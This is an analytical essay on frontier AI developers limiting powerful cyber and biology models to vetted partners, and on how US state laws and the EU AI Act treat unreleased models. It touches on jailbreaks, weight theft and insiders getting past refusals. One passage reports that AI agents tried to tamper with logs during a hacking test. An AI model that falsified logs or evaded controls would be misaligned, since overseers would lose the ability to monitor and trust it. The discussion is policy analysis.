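According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, officials' broader concern had grown since Anthropic warned that Mythos was good at finding flaws that hackers could exploit. David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said Amodei had come to Washington in April and in effect announced a cyber weapon. Sacks thought this had frightened people, but acknowledged there was some truth in it.

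The directive was poorly suited to the reported jailbreak. An American could use the same technique, and foreign nationals could still use GPT-5.5, which Anthropic said had the same level of ability. The jailbreak also doesn't explain the suspension of Mythos 5, because cyber defenders were using that model with the relevant safeguards already lifted. The government may have wanted to keep the underlying ability from foreign states and used export controls because they were available. It may also have had evidence it didn't share.

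Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for the AI security company Corridor, said that "pretty much nobody" in his industry saw a factual basis for the action. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones, which supports Anthropic's claim that the demonstrated ability was widely available. He also thought the decision would hurt the United States in its race with China. Stamos can't speak for the whole industry, but the newspaper reports that a broad group of security experts shared his criticism.

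On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and, at the government's request, limited it to a preview for about 20 partners, which it did not name publicly. NDTV Profit reports that the government approved the partners, while The New Indian Express reports only that OpenAI shared their names with the authorities. The partners were based in the United States, but their employees abroad could use the models, so the preview was less restrictive about nationality than the directive to Anthropic two weeks earlier.

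OpenAI complied but objected to the process. In a statement quoted by NDTV Profit, it said that government approval of customers shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the strongest models from people who need them, including security teams and partners abroad. It accepted the preview as the best route to a wider release within weeks, and hoped that a new executive order on voluntary government testing would make the process clearer for later releases. The objection was partly commercial, since OpenAI loses sales when it can't release a model, but defenders also lose time when a release is delayed.

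The restrictions didn't last long. Both Fable 5 and Sol were public by early August, so Fable was unavailable for at least two weeks and probably less than two months. OpenAI also staggered its next major release, GPT-6 Astra. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* that the model went to some cybersecurity customers on 3 September and then to other paying customers, but not to people on the free or cheapest plans.

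If Anthropic and Stamos were right about the alternatives, the suspension probably prevented very little misuse, because an attacker who lost access to Fable could switch to GPT-5.5 right away. A limit reduces misuse only if the restricted model can do something dangerous that attackers can't get elsewhere.

### How long a limit can hold

Restricting a model can work only until open-weight models match its capabilities, because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. AISI has put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

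Epoch's figure of four months for the gap may be a little low. Epoch also measured an average gap of 8 points on its capabilities index, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At the index's recent rate of increase, 8 points corresponds to six or seven months of progress.

Individual scores also suggest that open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, slightly below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months earlier. The margins of error overlap, so this is weak evidence. The later Kimi K3.1 Pro nearly tied with GPT-6 Astra on a different index, which suggests that the lag may be shrinking, though models with similar general scores can differ greatly in hacking ability.

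If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, one as strong as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's partners had in April, would appear between August and November 2026. Anthropic expected a longer wait, predicting on 2 June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027) and that some might release them without safeguards. Its estimate could be right even if the average lag is shorter, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large step in cyber ability. AISI could check whether open-weight models have caught up by running the latest ones on the simulated networks that Mythos Preview attacked.

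The value of the delay depends on how fast defenders use it. Suppose that defenders fix half of the remaining flaws every h months. After a head start of L months, the share still open to attack is

2^(−L/h)

| Time to fix half the remaining flaws | Still unfixed after 4 months | Still unfixed after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | Under 1% |
| 3 months | 40% | 20% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% |

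The repair times are invented, but they show why the same restriction can be very useful for one kind of software and nearly useless for another. A browser that updates itself belongs near the top of the table, while hospital equipment that needs a technician's visit, and may never be repaired, belongs near the bottom.

Anthropic's first partners found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws within about two months, and the company says that checking, reporting and patching them has become the bottleneck. Giving Mythos Preview to more people who search for flaws would therefore add to the backlog of unrepaired flaws unless they also helped with repairs. Many partners do use the model to write patches, and Anthropic was discussing with other organisations how to review and fix open-source software on a larger scale. This work does more to make defenders' head start useful than restricting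 the model for slightly longer would.

### Ways around a limit

An attacker could steal a restricted model's weights instead of waiting for an open-weight model. The theft would end the restriction at once, and few outsiders would know. Most approved customers send requests to a model that runs on the developer's or a cloud company's computers, so they don't hold the weights. Glasswing partners could reach Mythos Preview through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as through Anthropic. This is convenient for partners, but each additional system that runs the model also needs protection.

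When a public version has the same weights as the restricted model, jailbreaking it is an easier way to get the restricted capabilities. How much a jailbreak helps an attacker depends on how broad it is. One like the jailbreak reported in June, which reveals a few known flaws, adds almost nothing to what an attacker already has, while a universal jailbreak would give the public most of what Glasswing partners get.

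The remaining risk comes from approved users. Because Rosalind-5.5 has no real-time blocking, an employee with an account could get past its refusals and receive a harmful answer before anyone noticed. OpenAI uses automated classifiers and human reviewers to look for work that doesn't match the customer's approved purpose, and it can narrow or revoke access. These measures are better at stopping repeated misuse than at preventing a single harmful answer.

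The risk grows as a programme admits more people. If each of 200 organisations gives 50 employees access, there are 10,000 users. Suppose that one person in 100,000 would misuse the model. The chance that the programme includes at least one such person is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 10%

With 200,000 organisations of the same size, there would be 10 million users, including about 100 such people. Vetting can prevent much of the misuse while a programme is small. At the scale that Anthropic thinks defenders need, the model also needs safeguards that work on approved users. Anthropic said in June that, as far as it knew, no developer had yet built strong enough safeguards.

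Limits can still be useful despite these routes, because most would-be attackers can't steal weights or get a job at a drug company. Even a restriction that stops only unskilled attackers may prevent many attacks. But nobody can measure that benefit properly without knowing how many people tried to misuse a restricted model, how many succeeded, and what they would have used instead.

### Costs to people outside

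Small laboratories have the most trouble passing the governance test, because misconduct procedures, controls on insiders and a person in charge of safety cost about as much for ten scientists as for a hundred. OpenAI offers qualified organisations without an Enterprise account a managed workspace, which provides the software they need but not the staff or procedures.

Rosalind is now available worldwide, but the sponsored academic plan covers only US universities. A laboratory in Kenya or Germany can apply through its institution under a business contract, which is slower and costs money. Under the US plan, the head of a laboratory has to apply, approval covers only that laboratory, and researchers don't get the programming interface they would use to build Rosalind into their own software.

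OpenAI also has a programme that gives academics in a wider range of fields access to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, applicants must be faculty members or postdoctoral researchers in a supported country and must have published in their field within the past three years. The initial round is open only to research-intensive institutions selected by OpenAI. Doctoral students, independent scholars and staff at small teaching colleges can't apply in their own right.

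Biologists without access to Rosalind-6 may be missing less than they were in spring. The model shares its weights with the public GPT-6 Astra, so a laboratory without approval mainly lacks answers to the sensitive questions that Astra refuses. That matters a great deal to someone who studies dangerous viruses, but very little to someone who studies plant growth.

Restrictions based on nationality could cause problems even for approved organisations. After the June directive, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Under such a rule, an American university laboratory with students from six countries, for example, might have to exclude some of its own researchers or do without the model.

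Security teams outside the programmes can still use weaker tools. Anthropic sells Claude Security, which uses its public models to search code and suggest repairs. A team using it can find many ordinary flaws but will miss some that Mythos would catch. If attackers also have only public models, the team is no worse off than before. It falls behind if attackers break a public model's safeguards or run a capable open-weight model while the team is waiting for approval or using a model that refuses its requests.

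Mathematicians have a different complaint, because they can't apply to use an internal model at all. The dispute over priority for the Navier–Stokes proof showed that a company can use a model it doesn't sell to compete with its own academic customers. An academic may spend a year on a problem that the developer's agents finish in a week, which can end the career of a young researcher without a permanent job. The theorem benefits everyone, as the developer would argue, but credit and jobs go to whoever proves it first.

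### Where a few months matter

The case for restriction is strongest in cybersecurity, where defenders can use a few months of early access to make permanent repairs. It is stronger still when the software updates quickly, and it depends on the right people having access. A short restriction to 200 partners makes sense when those partners maintain software that billions of people use. After the urgent repairs, the case for including the many defenders still waiting grows, particularly once attackers have a comparable open-weight model. Anthropic roughly followed this reasoning when it moved from a chosen list to open applications within six months.

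A head start of four to seven months helps defenders less in biology than in software, because biology has no equivalent of a software update. Developing a vaccine, testing it and producing enough of it usually takes longer than that, and a laboratory can't prepare for every possible pathogen. The head start is more useful for measures that work against many threats, such as better detection of outbreaks. OpenAI's sponsored biodefence programme supports this kind of work.

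But biological harm can also be much larger and harder to reverse, which is a good reason to restrict the most dangerous answers for as long as possible. That reason supports narrow limits on requests that could help someone make a weapon, but not keeping medicinal chemistry or plant genetics from a laboratory that can't afford a compliance officer. A capable open-weight model would let people get around even narrow limits, so their value depends on whether open-model developers leave dangerous biology out of the training data and whether users can train it back in.

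There is little misuse to prevent in mathematics. A proof about fluid flow or prime numbers is almost useless to a criminal, though a general model that can find one may also be good at hacking. Developers could separate these abilities by selling a product that returns only proofs. If a developer were willing to give up its advantage over academics, this would give them most of what they now lack, at little risk to anyone else.

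## What the law requires of models that are never released

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the admission rules for their restricted models and can change them at will. The European Union and three American states have passed laws that impose duties on developers, but many of these duties begin only when a developer gives a model to somebody else. Whether a law covers a non-public model depends on whether it applies before release, whether it covers the developer's own use, and whether supplying a few clients counts as release.

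### The three state laws

Of the AI laws passed in California, New York and Illinois, only California's SB 53 was in force in early December 2026. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after a March 2026 amendment described in the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois' SB 315 takes effect the same day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*.

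The three laws share most of their definitions. A foundation model is trained on broad data, produces general output and can be adapted to many tasks. It counts as a "frontier model" if its training, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, used more than 10²⁶ operations. Only a handful of models exceed that threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

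| Law | In force | Compute threshold | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | 10²⁵ operations for presumed "systemic risk" | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 10²⁶ | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 10²⁶ | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
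| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | 10²⁶ | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Under all three state laws, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use. A single client is a third party, so giving a frontier model to a few vetted companies counts as deployment. The developer must then publish a transparency report. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. A system card can serve as the report.

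An exception covers third parties whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, such as safety testers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* extends it to those "researching" the model. A drug company that uses a model to study proteins probably wouldn't qualify, because it is researching proteins rather than the model.

A model that stays inside the company needs no transparency report, but large developers still have duties. The text of the California statute, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires them to publish and follow a safety framework that covers:

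- how they assess catastrophic risk from their own use of frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around their oversight
- how they review those assessments before deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally"
- how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering.

Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Large developers must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of this risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. In California the developer can choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the regulator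 must agree to it.

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois will give them 72 hours. Stealing the weights of an unreleased model counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured as a result. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists amendments that limited some types of incident to those causing actual harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For comparison, OpenAI reportedly spent $1.2 million looking for flaws in the Linux kernel.

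An incident that injures nobody can still qualify if a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to elicit such deception. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with logs, which might count as deception to get around controls. But the agents were taking a hacking test, and lawyers could argue about whether that test was also designed to elicit deception.

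### The EU AI Act

Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the EU AI Act probably covers much internal use too. The Act applies when a company puts an AI system (a model and the software around it) into service, including "for own use". The Act would therefore cover a company whose staff in the EU use an AI system for everyday work.

For general-purpose models, the scope clause mentions only placing a model on the market, but an explanatory recital adds that a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An internal coding agent fits this description because software connects the model to the company's files. A company could contest this, since a recital helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create duties by itself.

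The Act also has two research exemptions. One covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. The other covers systems developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Kwon and Casper think this second exemption covers a model deliberately trained to misbehave for a safety experiment. They think it shouldn't cover a model that speeds up a company's commercial AI development, but the boundary is untested.

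A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties for models with systemic risk. Signatories agree to assess a model's risks throughout its life and to report serious incidents, even if they never release the model. A detailed report on the model's capabilities and test results is due only when it goes on the market. For an internal model, regulators mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

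| Law | Does it apply before release? | Does it cover the developer's own use? | Does it cover a model sold to a few clients? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Partly, through risk assessment and incident reports | Probably, for operational use in the EU | Yes, if they are in the EU and no exemption applies |
| California SB 53 | Yes, through frameworks and incident reports | Yes, for large developers | Yes, above the compute threshold |
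| New York RAISE Act | Yes, and large developers must register | Yes, if the model is developed or run partly in New York | Yes, above the threshold and with a link to New York |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, and large developers must register | Yes, with yearly audits from 2028 | Yes, above the compute threshold |

### Why a release trigger fails

Legal duties that take effect at release don't apply to a model that its developer never releases. The company can use the model for years without owing a pre-release report, and a regulator can't put pressure on it by threatening to block a launch. For example, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request. But its ban on non-compliant deployment applies only when a model leaves "the custody of the developer", so a company that ignored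 a request could still use the model internally.

Amodei's waiting period and Patel's 90-day rule avoid this problem by restricting how a company may use a model it hasn't released.

Kwon and Casper find three gaps, which affect even the laws that mention internal use.

The scope of the rules is unclear because neither California nor New York defines "extensively" as it applies to internal use. The word could refer to the number of staff, the length of time, the computing power or how far the company relies on the results. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work used about 10,000 agents but lasted under four days, so it was extensive by computing power but not by duration.

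Assessments can also fall behind a changing model. Under the state laws, the developer explains how it decides that a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". The EU Code requires an update when a developer has reason to believe that its safety case has been "materially undermined", which also depends on the developer's judgement. If a company made ten changes that each improved a model's performance by 5%, it could treat each one as minor even though the total improvement would be about 63% (1.05¹⁰ − 1).

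Quarterly summaries don't solve this problem. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model began training on 28 August and was in use by 1 September. If OpenAI had sent California a summary on 31 August, the next might not have been due until the end of November, after GPT-6.2 Astra had gone on sale.

Finally, regulators lack the information they need to enforce the rules. A public model attracts user complaints, outside tests and press coverage, but an internal one doesn't. Even an agency with the power to demand documents can't ask about a model it doesn't know exists. California receives a "summary of any assessment", without the underlying data, and has no routine way to check it. New York's registration rule will identify the large developers, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires names, addresses, owners and contacts rather than a list of internal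 models.

Employees may be the only source of information about a breach. California's AI whistleblower protections cover employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, and large developers must let them report concerns anonymously. An engineer who only uses an internal model may have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

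Illinois passed its law after Kwon and Casper wrote, and the audits it requires partly fill the information gap. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls these audits the law's most significant departure from the other two laws. From 2028, an outside auditor must check every year whether a large developer has met its obligations, including those on internal use. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.

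But the auditor checks compliance and doesn't have to test any model. A developer whose framework is vague about internal use can pass without doing much. The developer can also remove trade secrets and security details from the copy it publishes and sends to the state.

### A protein model for one client

Suppose a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue trains a small general model using 10²⁴ operations. It then uses another 10²³ to train the model on protein sequences and gives the result to one biotechnology company. OpenAI's arrangement with Retro was similar, though these figures are invented. The state laws count both stages of training:

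10²⁴ + 10²³ = 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations

The protein model's training compute is about 1% of the 10²⁶-operation threshold, so it isn't a frontier model. The developer, whatever its revenue, doesn't have to publish a transparency report on the model or include it in the safety framework. If the model had been trained with enough compute, giving it to one client would have counted as deployment. Even then, a model that produces only protein sequences might not be general enough to count as a foundation model.

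Whether the law covers the small model could depend on how the developer made it. If the developer trained it from scratch, only that training counts toward the total. If the developer removed parts of a frontier model and trained what remained, it arguably modified "a preceding foundation model", and the frontier model's original training counts too. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 started from the general model GPT-5.5, so its total would include GPT-5.5's, which makes it more likely to be covered.

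Some duties still reach the developer because of its other models, assuming that at least one is a frontier model:

- If staff used a frontier model to write code or generate training data for the protein model, that was internal use. The safety framework and the confidential summaries have to cover any catastrophic risk from it.
- California's whistleblower protections apply to catastrophic risks from any foundation model, whatever its size. A safety employee could therefore report a danger from the protein model if it is still general enough to qualify. Illinois protects reports about frontier models only, apart from reports that the developer has broken the law.
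- The developer has to register in New York and Illinois if it develops or runs a frontier model there, but the filing wouldn't mention the protein model.

California and Illinois encourage developers to report serious incidents involving smaller foundation models but don't require it.

In the EU, the model would fall below the 10²⁵ level at which the Act presumes systemic risk, and it might be too specialised to count as general-purpose. If the client used it only for scientific research, the research exemption could apply. It is less clear whether the exemption would cover designing a drug for sale. Kwon and Casper's argument about commercial AI development suggests that it wouldn't, but they don't discuss drug companies. If the client worked only in the United States, the Act probably wouldn't apply at all.

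Compute thresholds are a reasonable way to find the most capable general models, but, as the example shows, they can miss a much smaller model that could be dangerous in one field. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may also pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation may be needed. From January 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

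### Voluntary federal arrangements

No federal statute fills these gaps, but the government has two voluntary arrangements with developers. President Trump signed the first, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June 2026. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents it as an alternative to "overly burdensome regulation".

The order requires agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities and decide which models are advanced enough to be "covered". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before release, and work with it to choose trusted partners for early access. The order doesn't authorise compulsory licensing or approval, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

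Accounts differ on which release ends the 30 days. Taft describes government access before release to the trusted partners, while PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) describes access before public release. The government could test a restricted model before the first client used it if Taft's account is right, but if PBS's is, a developer could supply selected clients indefinitely before testing was expected. A model used only internally has no release date under either account.

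The government can still intervene in other ways, as it did with its June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The second arrangement is an accord that Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed on 29 September. NDTV Profit reported that it covers internal controls and outside auditors. Those commitments could apply to an unreleased model because they concern how a company is run. But the accord isn't legally enforceable, so a company that broke it could harm its reputation but wouldn't risk a fine.

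### Research burdens and trade secrets

The main objection to regulating internal use is that it would slow research and expose secrets. AI researchers constantly modify models, and most of the variants are short-lived. If each one needed a formal assessment, a team might avoid useful experiments, including safety experiments. The White House has argued more broadly that government oversight of models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", as quoted in King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. Competitors or foreign spies could also learn from reports on internal models what a company has built and how.

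Confidential reporting can limit both problems. California exempts the summaries of internal risk from its public records law and lets only officials who need the information see them. Illinois lets a developer restrict what auditors copy and require them to read documents on the developer's premises. Kwon and Casper point out that banking, nuclear and drug regulators already handle commercially sensitive information. A state agency could still be hacked, but a short summary would reveal much less to a thief than the model's weights or training methods would.

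Keeping reports secret does less to reduce the work of reporting, which depends on how often a developer has to report and what it has to cover. A quarterly summary is a small task for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. Asking for the underlying test data, as Kwon and Casper suggest, would make the summary easier to check but would give developers more work.

A sensible trigger for legal requirements could exempt most experiments. Kwon and Casper discuss basing it on what a model does, such as work the company relies on, or on whether its total inference compute exceeds a limit. Regulators would find a compute limit easier to verify. For example, a limit of 10 billion output tokens would have covered the Navier–Stokes work, which used about 130 billion, and exempted small tests. But it would not have covered Claude's 31-million-token run on the zeta function, so a rule based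 only on volume could miss a very capable model that needs little computing power.
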